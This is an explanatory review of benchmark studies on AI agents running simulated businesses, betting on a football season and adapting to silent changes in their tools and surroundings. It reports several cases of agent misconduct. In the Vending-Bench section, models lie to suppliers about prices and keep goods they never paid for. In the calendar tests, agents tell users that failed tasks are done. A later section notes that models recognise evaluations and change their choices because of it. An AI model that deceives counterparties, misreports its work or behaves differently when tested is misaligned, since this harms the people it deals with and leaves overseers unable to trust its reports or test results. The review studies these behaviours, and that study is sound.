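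Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups, which competitors copy slowly. The share was 51% for Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 11% for Grok 4.20. The two stronger models also made more contingency plans. Chen and colleagues measured this by counting the word "if", which is crude, but their examples from the models' notes contain such plans.

Each of these comparisons covers only five models. None shows that adopting the habit would improve a model's results, because a model that analyzes the market well will probably also forecast better, advertise better and spend on the right customers.

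The notes also show how long each model kept looking for new ideas. Fable 5 was still changing its plan late in the run. Opus 4.8 tried many things early but became passive once it had plenty of cash. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, soon settled into cutting costs and waiting.

Two of the three profitable runs ended with no customers. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base and lost all of it midway through the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Only Fable 5 kept customers into the final week. The score doesn't penalize losing customers by the end because it counts only cash, and payments that subscribers would make after day 500 add nothing to it. An owner who wanted a working company at the end would rank these runs differently.

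The harness made a large difference. Fable 5 did worse in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code than in the simple harness built for the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Both models took fewer turns per simulated day in the commercial tools. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because those tools' instructions are meant for software engineering. The simple harness deletes the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, keeping only its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Earlier information, such as last month's prices, is then available to the agent only if it is in that file or in the database.

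### How much to stake on a belief

When a simulated company fails, it is hard to tell whether the agent running it made bad forecasts or used good ones poorly. Betting makes this easier to tell, because each bet has stated odds and a result soon after. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a betting account for the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, English football's top division.

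The benchmark takes its name from John Kelly, who in 1956 worked out how much to stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a bet pays r pounds of profit for each pound staked, and wins with probability p. The share of the bankroll that makes it grow fastest in the long run is

f* = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

At even odds r is 1, so a bettor who believes that a team has a 55% chance of winning stakes 10% of the bankroll. If the belief is right, the typical bankroll grows by 82% over 120 such bets. If the true chance is 48%, 48% of bets multiply the bankroll by 1.1 and the rest multiply it by 0.9. After 120 bets, the typical bankroll is

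(1.1^0.48 × 0.9^0.52)^120 ≈ 0.34

of its original size. An error of seven percentage points has turned a large gain into the loss of two-thirds of the money.

Many bettors protect themselves by staking only part of the Kelly amount. With a quarter of it (2.5% in this example), the typical bankroll grows by 30% if the bettor's belief is right and shrinks by 15% if the true chance of winning is 48%.

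To make money, a bettor's probabilities have to be closer to the truth than the ones implied by the odds. Let p* be the true probabilities, q the market's and p the bettor's. If the odds are fair, the expected growth per bet, in logarithms, is

g = D(p* ‖ q) − D(p* ‖ p),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth. In the example, the market's 50% is only 0.0008 away from the true 48%, and the bettor's 55% is 0.0098 away. The bankroll therefore shrinks by about 0.9% per bet. The same bettor would make money from a market that was even further from the truth.

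### One football season

Before each of the season's 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. Afterwards it receives the results and detailed statistics on the players. It also has match results going back to 1993 and a computer on which to build statistical models, and it typically uses 500 to 1,000 tool calls in a season. Grady and colleagues published these results in April 2026, from five runs of each model:

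| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything, mainly because the models forecast poorly. On the bets they placed, all five models gave probabilities that were on average less accurate than the market's, so even perfect bet sizing would not have made them profitable. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 came closest to the market's accuracy and lost the least.

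Some of the errors came from relying on data from past seasons that differed from the current one. Three clubs had just been promoted to the division. One of them, Luton Town, had not played in it since 1992, so the league records contained no Luton matches. In 22 of 25 runs, the agent had no general method for handling newly promoted clubs. In one GLM-5 run, the agent noticed on the first matchday that its apparent advantage in betting on Luton came from missing data. It stopped betting on Luton but kept betting on the other two promoted clubs.

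Draws caused a similar problem. Of the season's 380 matches, 82 were draws (22%), compared with a historical average of 97 (26%). GLM-5 assumed a fixed 25%. In one run it wrote three critiques of its own performance, each naming the draw rate as a cause of its losses, but never corrected the assumption. This differs from belief inertia, in which an agent keeps acting on an outdated belief, because GLM-5 had already identified the error.

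The models failed at staking in the same way. Almost every model discussed the Kelly formula, but in 9 runs the agent used no principled method to set its stakes, and in 7 it wrote code for Kelly stakes but never ran it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes, but repeated errors in its tool calls kept it from using the function. The run ended when the model accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

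In 8 runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season ended. One Kimi K2.5 run produced six "final" summaries while its bankroll was still falling, and placed no bets for about 18 matchdays. A long task gives an agent many chances to conclude wrongly that it has finished. A harness could prevent this mistake by checking the calendar.

### Could anyone have made a profit?

Bookmakers build a margin into their odds. In KellyBench the margin was about 5.3%, so a bet with a true 50% chance of winning pays about 90p of profit per pound staked instead of £1, and a bettor has to win 52.7% of such bets to break even. A bettor who believes the chance is 55% should then stake 5% of the bankroll, half as much as at fair odds.

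The market is also unusually hard to beat. Economists regard Premier League odds as among the most accurate of any betting market. The agents faced closing odds, which bookmakers set just before kick-off, when they may know line-ups that the agents did not have.

The rules required at least one bet on every matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny. Each agent had £220, which Grady and colleagues scaled up to £100,000 when reporting results. An agent that staked a penny on each of 120 matchdays could have lost at most £1.20, about half a percent of its money, which would have beaten every model's average. One GPT-5.4 run did switch to penny bets after concluding that it had no advantage over the market. The other agents' losses therefore also reflect a failure to recognise when to bet only the minimum.

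A single season is a small sample. Grady and colleagues simulated many seasons by resampling Opus 4.6's daily returns, and about a third of the simulated seasons were profitable. GPT-5.4 could easily have ranked above Opus 4.6 by chance, but the gap between those two models and Kimi K2.5 is probably not due to chance.

They respond to these objections that the agents left much of the available data unused. With advice from people who had worked at quantitative betting funds, they wrote a rubric of 45 criteria, worth 52 points, for judging a strategy without looking at its profit. The criteria include whether the agent uses fractional Kelly stakes, treats promoted teams separately and tracks changes in each team's strength. Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, with 8.8%. Agents with higher scores tended to have better returns. However, the rubric gives points for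 careful staking, which itself reduces the risk of ruin, so some correlation between scores and avoiding ruin is expected.

Grady and colleagues then gave Opus 4.6 the rubric. Its score rose to 55% and most of its loss disappeared, leaving an average return of −0.7% over three runs. A person with two years' experience of football modelling and a week for the task scored 73.1% on the rubric and made a 5.1% return. This bettor tried about 260 statistical features, kept fewer than 10, and placed only 39 bets all season. By the bettor's own probabilities, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money, so one profitable season is weak evidence that anyone could reliably beat these odds, but better evidence that the models could have lost less.

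Opus 4.6's average result got worse when it was given a research report and more than 30 papers on football prediction and betting. It read the report but not all of the papers, and its rubric score did not change. It did use the Dixon–Coles model more often, a 1997 method that experts now consider outdated. Switching to Claude Code did not improve results either. Each change was tested in three runs, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit.

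### Failing to adapt, or failing at business?

An agent can score low in these simulations because it fails to adapt or because it is bad at running the business, though low scores are often taken as evidence that models cannot adapt. Suppose the lamp shop's agent makes a loss in a year when supplier A doubles its price to £16 in April. A second run could set the price at £16 from January. If the agent also does badly in that run, it lacks business skill. If it does well, it failed to adapt to the price change in the first run.

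In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of having to adapt when they weakened or removed the competitors in a set of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better without them. But a market without competitors is easier for any company, including one that never changes its plan, so the improvement does not show how much of the difficulty came from having to adapt.

The researchers also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and no model they tested made a profit. They conclude that models perform poorly even on short-term goals. The result is only weak evidence for this, because a sound investment may take longer than 50 days to pay off. Fable 5's best full-length run, for example, had lost more than a third of its cash by day 30.

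In KellyBench, Grady and colleagues found that runs that kept updating their statistical models lost 11.1% on average, while runs that never did lost 70.0%. However, the fully adaptive runs they identify came from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which lost 7.9% and 11.2% on average over all their runs, so the adaptive runs did no better than usual for those models. The difference may arise because stronger models adapt more often, rather than because adapting helped them.

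If business skill were one general ability, the same models should do well in every simulation. The models that appear in both Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench do not:

| Model | Vending-Bench 2, average balance | CEO-Bench, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $70,620 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11,313,982 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $54,327 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $33,260 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about $5,700 | $12,630,078 |

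Fable 5 ranks last of the five in one column and first in the other. Some of this difference may come from comparing an average with a best run, or from differences in harness and settings. But the businesses also call for different strategies. A vending machine earns steadily once the agent has found decent suppliers, so the agent has little need to risk much money at once. NovaMind has to spend heavily for weeks before it earns anything, so Opus 4.7's preference for protecting cash suits it poorly.

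### Have newer models changed the rankings?

On Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018, about half of Gemini 4 Carbon's balance. The order at the top is less certain, because Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, which is less than the ±$1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's average.

Newer or more expensive models do not always earn more in a simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than the $11,182 its predecessor, Opus 5, made. Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422. GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 in a simulated year that cost $104 in fees, while a year with Opus 5.5 cost $476.

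Some of the money came from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. A high score does not require deception, since GPT-6 Astra earned more than either model and never lied. The final balance combines profit from good planning with profit from invented quotes, and real suppliers might check such claims or stop dealing with the shop.

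新智元 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from the paper about the test. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices and it bargained weakly, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought the model's reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor result.

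This kind of suspicion is common enough to affect other simulations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released alongside Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, internal signs indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic does not report how the choices changed, so it is unclear whether such a model would plan better or worse with a real company.

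The newest models in CEO-Bench's published results are Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and KellyBench's models are older still. Their rankings describe the models of spring and summer 2026. Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen since then, so the fixed rules and the bookmakers may no longer beat the newest models. KellyBench also becomes harder to interpret with newer models. All the models tested may have seen the season's results in training, and GPT-5.4 recalled the score of one match in its reasoning before setting it aside. Grady and colleagues instructed agents to follow a statistical strategy and saw no sign of cheating, but a more capable model could use remembered results without showing it. The researchers plan to move to live matches once models start to do well.

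Tests with real customers avoid both problems, since nobody knows the results in advance and the consequences are real. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. By early December 2026, a business called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and another called Same Day Funeral Programs had made two and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so it is too early to compare these results with the simulated ones.

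## Do models notice when the world has changed under their plan?

The tests with simulated businesses could not separate a failure to adapt from a lack of business skill. A clearer test gives an agent the same task twice, once in a fixed world and once in a world that changes while the agent is planning. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with trips, meals and meetings in simulations of six real cities. The agent can search a map, check opening hours, read local notices and move a simulated clock forward. In the changing version, a restaurant might close or an accident might delay a journey before the agent submits its plan.

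Nine models attempted 149 such pairs, three times each. They succeeded in 19.1% of runs when the world stayed fixed and in 5.7% when it changed. When irrelevant changes happened as well, success fell to 4.0%. The changing tasks were also graded on whether the agent rechecked its information, so stricter grading may explain part of the drop.

To adapt, an agent has to look for a change, work out what it means for the plan, and alter its decision. It can fail at any step. The lamp shop's agent has to read April's invoice, conclude that supplier B is now cheaper, and send May's order to B. If it never reads the invoice, or reads it and orders from A anyway, the shop loses £500 a month either way, but the two failures need different remedies.

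### Missing an update, or reading it and not acting

In one LiveGeo run, Claude Opus 5 had to arrange dinner for eight people. It checked a restaurant, The Buttery, at 11:14, moved the clock to 12:30 and submitted its plan without checking again. In the meantime, The Buttery had closed for a private function and the group's only vegetarian had dropped the requirement for vegetarian food, so another restaurant was the right choice.

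In the other run, the agent had to say whether a trip with a 20-minute meeting on the way would fit into 56 minutes. It first estimated 50 minutes. It later found a traffic notice that added 12 minutes, raised its estimate to 62 and wrote that the trip could not be completed in time, but it still marked the trip as feasible in its final answer. GLM-5 failed at a similar point in KellyBench when it kept its assumed draw rate.

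Missed updates were much more common. The models made 72% to 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time. After a change that mattered, only 20.6% of runs included a query about what had changed. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to assign one main cause to each failed run, and in 79.4% of cases that cause was a failure to monitor changes. These assigned causes understate problems at later steps, because runs that missed the update never reached those steps.

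The agent saw every relevant update in 14.1% of runs. It made the correct decision in only 43.1% of those runs. In another 36.4% of them, it reported the changes correctly but still made the wrong decision.

In another test, three models received all the relevant updates directly. They succeeded in 21.9% of runs in the fixed world, 16.3% when the world changed and they received the updates, and 7.2% when they had to find the updates themselves. So about 9 of the 15 percentage points they lost came from having to find the updates, and the other 6 from failing to use them.

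### A calendar field changes its name

An agent has less reason to look for changes when its usual method has always worked. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether past success makes agents miss changes in their tools. They built a simple calendar, task list and mail program, each in two versions that differ in one detail. An agent completes a task on one version, then receives a similar task on either the same version, where its experience is still valid, or the other version, where it is out of date. For comparison, other agents receive only the second task.

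The earlier task counts only if the agent completes it correctly, so the agent's experience is always with a method that worked. The experiment covered six models and 12,624 episodes.

In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar then renames this field "guests". When the user asks for another meeting, the tool's definition in the agent's prompt lists "guests", but the agent writes "attendees" again. The calendar ignores the unrecognised field and creates a meeting with no participants, and the agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled. An agent that hasn't done the earlier task uses "guests" and succeeds.

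In other cases a number's allowed range stays the same but its meaning changes. Priority 1 might change from the highest to the lowest, or the unit of a duration from minutes to seconds. The services always accept the outdated request.

| What the agent can find out | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
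| Documentation is complete, and the tool definition also lists the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Documentation is complete, and only it gives the number's new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Documentation is complete, and only it gives the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess, and they succeeded when the service matched their guess. Agents with valid experience knew the answer because the earlier request had stated it. After a change, that knowledge made them do worse than the agents that guessed. Xu and colleagues preregistered most of their predictions for complete documentation, but not the tests with incomplete documentation.

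Users would rarely learn of these failures from the agent. Among runs with complete documentation and out-of-date experience, 348 failed, and in 347 of those the agent reported that it had done the task.

### Why useful experience becomes harmful

Experience makes agents faster partly because it lets them skip the documentation. When the documentation was incomplete, agents with valid experience needed 3.1 model calls per task, compared with 5.1 for agents without experience. They searched the documentation before acting in 2% of runs, compared with 35%. Skipping the search does no harm in a stable environment, but after a silent change, the search might have revealed that something was different.

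With complete documentation, the agents' reasoning referred to the earlier task about equally often whether their experience was valid (24% of runs) or out of date (25%). Their reason for skipping this step was therefore not that they had judged their experience to be current. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the tool definition no longer listed a field, but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

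Whether an agent should rely on experience therefore depends on how often the world changes. Let q be the chance that a service has silently changed since the agent last used it. With incomplete documentation, an experienced agent succeeds in 100(1 − q) + 23q percent of tasks, compared with 63% for an agent without experience. The experienced agent does better when q is below 48%. When complete documentation gives the meaning of the number, the threshold drops to about 21%, because agents without experience can look up the answer. When the tool definition already lists the right field, experience can reduce the number of calls but cannot raise the success rate.

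More experience made the problem worse. Agents succeeded in 46% of tasks on a changed service after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. The effect of out-of-date experience also depended on how the agent stored it. Compared with valid experience, out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task stayed in the conversation, 27 points when the agent wrote its own memory file, and 30 points when it saved a reusable script.

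Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, found a larger drop in success on tasks that involve apps for payments, messages and music. An agent attempted each task six times, and the data behind the task changed silently after the third attempt. Agents that retrieved notes from similar past tasks succeeded 83.4% of the time before the change and 18.4% after it, while agents with no memory succeeded 68.9% of the time after it. When the data stayed the same, agents with notes succeeded at an almost constant rate across attempts, so the change caused the drop, not repetition.

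If a friend's old phone number now belongs to a stranger, an agent that relies on its notes may pay the stranger. After the change, the agents with notes acted on the wrong target 143 times, compared with once for the agents without memory. The main tests used small models, but their notes failed for the same reason as the calendar agent's experience. The notes were accurate when the agents wrote them, but the agents did not check them again.

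### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the final task, each time with out-of-date experience in the conversation. In this table, "system prompt" means the standing instructions at the start of the agent's prompt.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | |
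| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the stored result | 91% | 69% |
| Service returns the stored record after each change | 79% | |

Telling agents that the service had changed and referring them to the documentation barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation worked only when it was next to the request. In the system prompt, it lowered success, perhaps because 98% of agents followed it in the earlier task but only 4% did in the final one. Most had therefore read only the old documentation, which may have made them more confident in the old method. When the documentation was incomplete, even an instruction next to the request hardly helped, because the documentation didn't contain the answer.

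Checking the stored result worked with both complete and incomplete documentation. The agents usually still sent the outdated request, but then saw that the meeting had no participants and corrected it. This took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 for agents with valid experience. Having the service return the stored record took fewer calls, 4.6 per task, but was less reliable. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the error and did not try again.

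Some models check their results without being told to. When the tool definition listed the new field or the documentation explained the number, Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result and succeeded in every run with out-of-date experience. MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded in 5% of runs. Across all six models, runs that made the outdated request succeeded in 94 of 97 cases when the model then checked the result, and in 1 of 184 when it did not.

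Agents also copied checks from earlier tasks. When the researchers wrote the earlier task and included a check, 84% of agents checked their work in the final task, and success rose from 46% to 88%. Tests of agent memory that use histories written this way can therefore miss most of the failures.

The six models were mostly small or inexpensive and ran in a minimal harness, so the findings may not carry over to stronger models or to harnesses that check results by default.

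### Measuring a belief before and after the evidence arrives

An agent that receives a record showing its error and still does nothing is displaying belief inertia, which means acting on an earlier belief after evidence has shown it to be out of date. Most of the failures with renamed fields and new meanings differ because the agent never looked at the evidence.

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied belief inertia in text simulations of household tasks. In one case, an agent sees a knife on a countertop and then goes looking for a knife. The researchers collected 100 cases in which two trained agents ignored what they had just observed. They then measured what each agent believed by adding a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether a key is in a box, and comparing the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. The formula is

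A = y × [(yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it)],

where y is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The subtraction removes the model's general tendency to answer yes or no to that question. A positive A means that the agent's belief is correct, and a larger value indicates more confidence.

Before the agents acted, A was close to zero. After they acted but before they saw the result, they already held a strong, wrong belief about what it would be. Seeing the result moved A only slightly towards the truth. A stayed negative, meaning the agents still held the wrong belief.

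The researchers then added a correct description of the world to the agents' history. A became positive, and the agents completed many more of the tasks. This is good evidence that the agents could have acted correctly if they had updated their beliefs. But the description restated the whole situation at the end of the prompt, so part of the gain may come from repetition or extra facts. The researchers had also chosen cases where the agents ignored an observation, so the results do not show how common belief inertia is.

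One method tested in the same work has the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what it observes, and revise a written summary of the world before acting. It raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate by 0.7 to 8 percentage points, depending on the test and the prompting method. Gains for small trained models were often larger, up to 31.6 points.

### Tools that swap names

An agent can also notice a change but respond to it inefficiently. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_efc8", so they must learn what each tool does by using it. Each episode has five tasks, and the benchmark swaps the names of seven tools between tasks. A call is outdated if it uses a name that the swap has made invalid. Some models also attempted the episodes with a memory in which they recorded what each tool did.

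| Model | Outdated calls per task | With memory | Episodes completed | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 | 25% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 35% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.33 | | 100% | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | | 0% | |

Some outdated calls are unavoidable, since the only way an agent can discover that a name has moved is to use it. Each task needs four tools and a quarter of the names move, so an agent that knew all the tools would make about one outdated call per task. A low number is not always a good sign. GPT-5.4 made few outdated calls because it tended to give up early.

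Memory reduced outdated calls for two models but increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because the model left old entries in its notes. Sonnet 4.5 still completed more episodes with memory than without. Each figure comes from 20 episodes, so a difference of 5 percentage points is a single episode.

In one episode, Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling a file-search tool by name after that name had been reassigned to a different tool, which returned empty lists. The model treated the empty lists as a sign that the file's name might have a different ending, rather than that it was using the wrong tool, and tried several variations.

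When tool names have been shuffled, an agent can find the tool it needs with few extra calls. Suppose the file reader's name now runs the network tool. The network tool's old name must now run something else, so the agent tries that name next. If that doesn't run the file reader either, the agent tries the old name of whichever tool just ran, and so on. The names move in a single loop of seven, so this takes at most six extra calls, and an average of 4.25 per task.

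Gemini 3.1 Pro used 5.6 times as many extra actions as this, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.5 times as many. Gemini tried the next name in the loop about as often as it would have by picking at random (11.0%, compared with 10.8% by chance), and Sonnet 5 did so only slightly more often than chance (14.1%, compared with 10.6%). Both reached the first swap without having identified all the tools, which made their searches longer. Allowing Sonnet 5 to reason for longer raised its completion rate from 60% to 100%, but did not make it use the loop more often. These models adapted by searching persistently, which works only if they have enough calls left.

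### When a familiar assumption fails

The swapped names are artificial, but *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines assumptions that agents make in ordinary computer work. The agents type commands into a terminal, a text interface for controlling a computer. The researchers had GPT-5.5 solve each task, then identified an assumption behind its solution, such as having permission to save files in a certain folder. They made that assumption false without telling the agent, and kept the changed task only if the old solution failed and an adapted one worked.

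On the largest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% after the change. Models that did well on the original tasks did not always adapt well. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 before the change (94.5% and 92.7%), but much lower after it (61.9% and 74.7%).

Models that recognise a change equally often can still differ in how well they adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 found the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 because it helped create the tasks, and the researchers kept only the changed versions that it had solved at least once. GPT-5.5 also judged which stage each run had reached.

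Training can improve success on changed tasks, especially when some of the training tasks contain a broken assumption. When Singh and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B only on ordinary tasks, its success rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks, but from 7.1% to just 11.1% on changed ones. When half the training tasks contained a broken assumption, success on changed tasks rose to between 27.6% and 29.5%, with no loss on unchanged ones. It reached 37.9% when the model also had to label the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, during training and testing.

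### Do stronger models notice more often?

In LiveGeo, Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, kept up with changes better than the strongest models did. Changes reduced its success rate from 26.2% to 14.1%, compared with drops from 21.5% to 4.7% for Claude Opus 5 and from 18.1% to 2.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 26 queries per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 9, but making more queries did not reliably reveal more of the relevant changes. Models that made a larger share of their queries late in the task tended to succeed more often, though with only nine models, this correlation is weak evidence that late queries caused the success.

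In ScrambleToolBench, by contrast, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with swapped names, while Sonnet 4.5 completed 35%. The swaps produce visible errors or unexpected results, so the agent doesn't have to look for them. Greater capability seems to help agents more with responding to evidence they have already seen than with deciding when to look for it.

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 50 mazes. The test showed how the models respond when an action has no effect, though it did not involve a change partway through. Astra solved 11 mazes and Opus 5.5 solved 7, while no earlier model solved more than 4. Every failure by either model ended in a stall. For Opus 5.5, 59% of the last 30 actions before a stall changed nothing. Both models also applied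 familiar conventions to unfamiliar objects in the maze, which is similar to relying on out-of-date experience.

### Loud and silent changes

A change is loud if it produces an error or a notice, and silent if the old method still appears to work. The same change can be loud in some cases and silent in others. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps using an old description of a database after someone has renamed its columns. Some of the agent's queries fail, and others run but return wrong results.

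Agents cope better with changes that are announced, provided the notice is detailed enough. When Singh and colleagues told agents exactly what had changed, the agents regained an average of 71.7% of the success they had lost. In LiveGeo, giving agents the updates recovered about 62% of the loss. In the calendar and task-list tests, agents were told only that the service had been updated, and they recovered less than a tenth. They still had to look up what had changed, and most did not.

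Explicit errors also help agents recover. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues in which agents recovered 37% less often from failures without an explicit error than from failures with one. Many real services do not produce such errors. In SilentProbe, another 2026 study they cite, four of five live services ignored an unrecognised field instead of rejecting the request.

If the calendar had rejected unknown fields, the agent would have received an error when it used the old name of the renamed field, though Xu and colleagues did not test this. That check would not have caught the change in duration from minutes to seconds, because 45 is a valid number in both versions. The agent can discover a change of units only by finding a current description of the unit or by checking how long the meeting in the calendar lasts.

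## Does the same situation produce the same plan twice?

A model can produce a different plan even when nothing relevant has changed. This is the reverse of the error an agent makes when it misses a price rise and keeps a plan it should change. The simplest way to check for it is to send the model the same prompt more than once.

The same prompt can produce different plans because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Even then, the results can differ, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model takes, and every later token depends on that choice.

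### Once in k runs, or every time

Suppose a model picks the right supplier in 80% of runs. Over five runs, it has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of picking the right supplier at least once and a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of doing so every time. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Pass@k suits someone who can check several plans and keep a good one, while pass^k suits a shop owner who lets the agent place the orders and needs the right answer every month.

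These figures assume that every task has the same 80% chance of success. If the model always solved four-fifths of the tasks and never solved the rest, both measures would be 80% for any k.

Real results fall between these extremes. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed attempts by 22 models at 108 tasks in office, web and programming software, with three runs for each pairing of model and task. The models solved 12.5% of the pairings every time, 22.5% sometimes and 65% never. If every pairing had shared the average success rate of 24%, the models would have solved about 55% at least once, rather than 35%, and about 1% every time, rather than 12.5%. The models repeated most of their failures, but their successes were much less consistent. Of the pairings they solved at least once, they solved only 36% every time.

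### The Princeton evaluation

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and paying refunds. The researchers used the 26 airline tasks that others had checked for errors. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so agents running at higher temperatures may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

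Their outcome consistency score, (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, is easier to interpret alongside a count of the tasks each model solved. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a success rate of 79.5% and a score of 0.829. The figures are 60.3% and 0.795 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and 20.5% and 0.761 in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures fit three runs and cannot come from five. With three runs, the score and success rate together determine the following counts, in some cases to within a task or two:

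| Model | Outcome consistency | Solved all three times | Solved once or twice | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.83 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.76 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |

Claude 3 Haiku scores nearly as high as GPT-5.5 on consistency because it failed most of the tasks every time. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows the same effect. The least accurate agent answers 12.9% of questions correctly and the most accurate answers 79.2%, but both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

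This affects the evaluation's main conclusion, that reliability has improved slowly while accuracy has risen quickly. Rabanser and colleagues average their scores for consistency, robustness and stated confidence into one reliability score. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines both sets of tasks, that score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

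Outcome consistency has risen slowly partly because it gives full credit to tasks that an agent fails every time. On τ-bench, it rose by only 0.07 between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, while the number of tasks solved every time rose from at most 3 to at least 18. Rabanser and colleagues chose this scoring to separate reliability from ability. They argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because the user can identify those tasks and guard against them. But an owner who needs a working plan every month would learn more from the share of tasks solved every time.

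In the evaluation, small models were also often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, and so vary more between runs. Scores from the first version of the paper are not comparable with the current ones, because the original formula gave zero to any task with mixed results.

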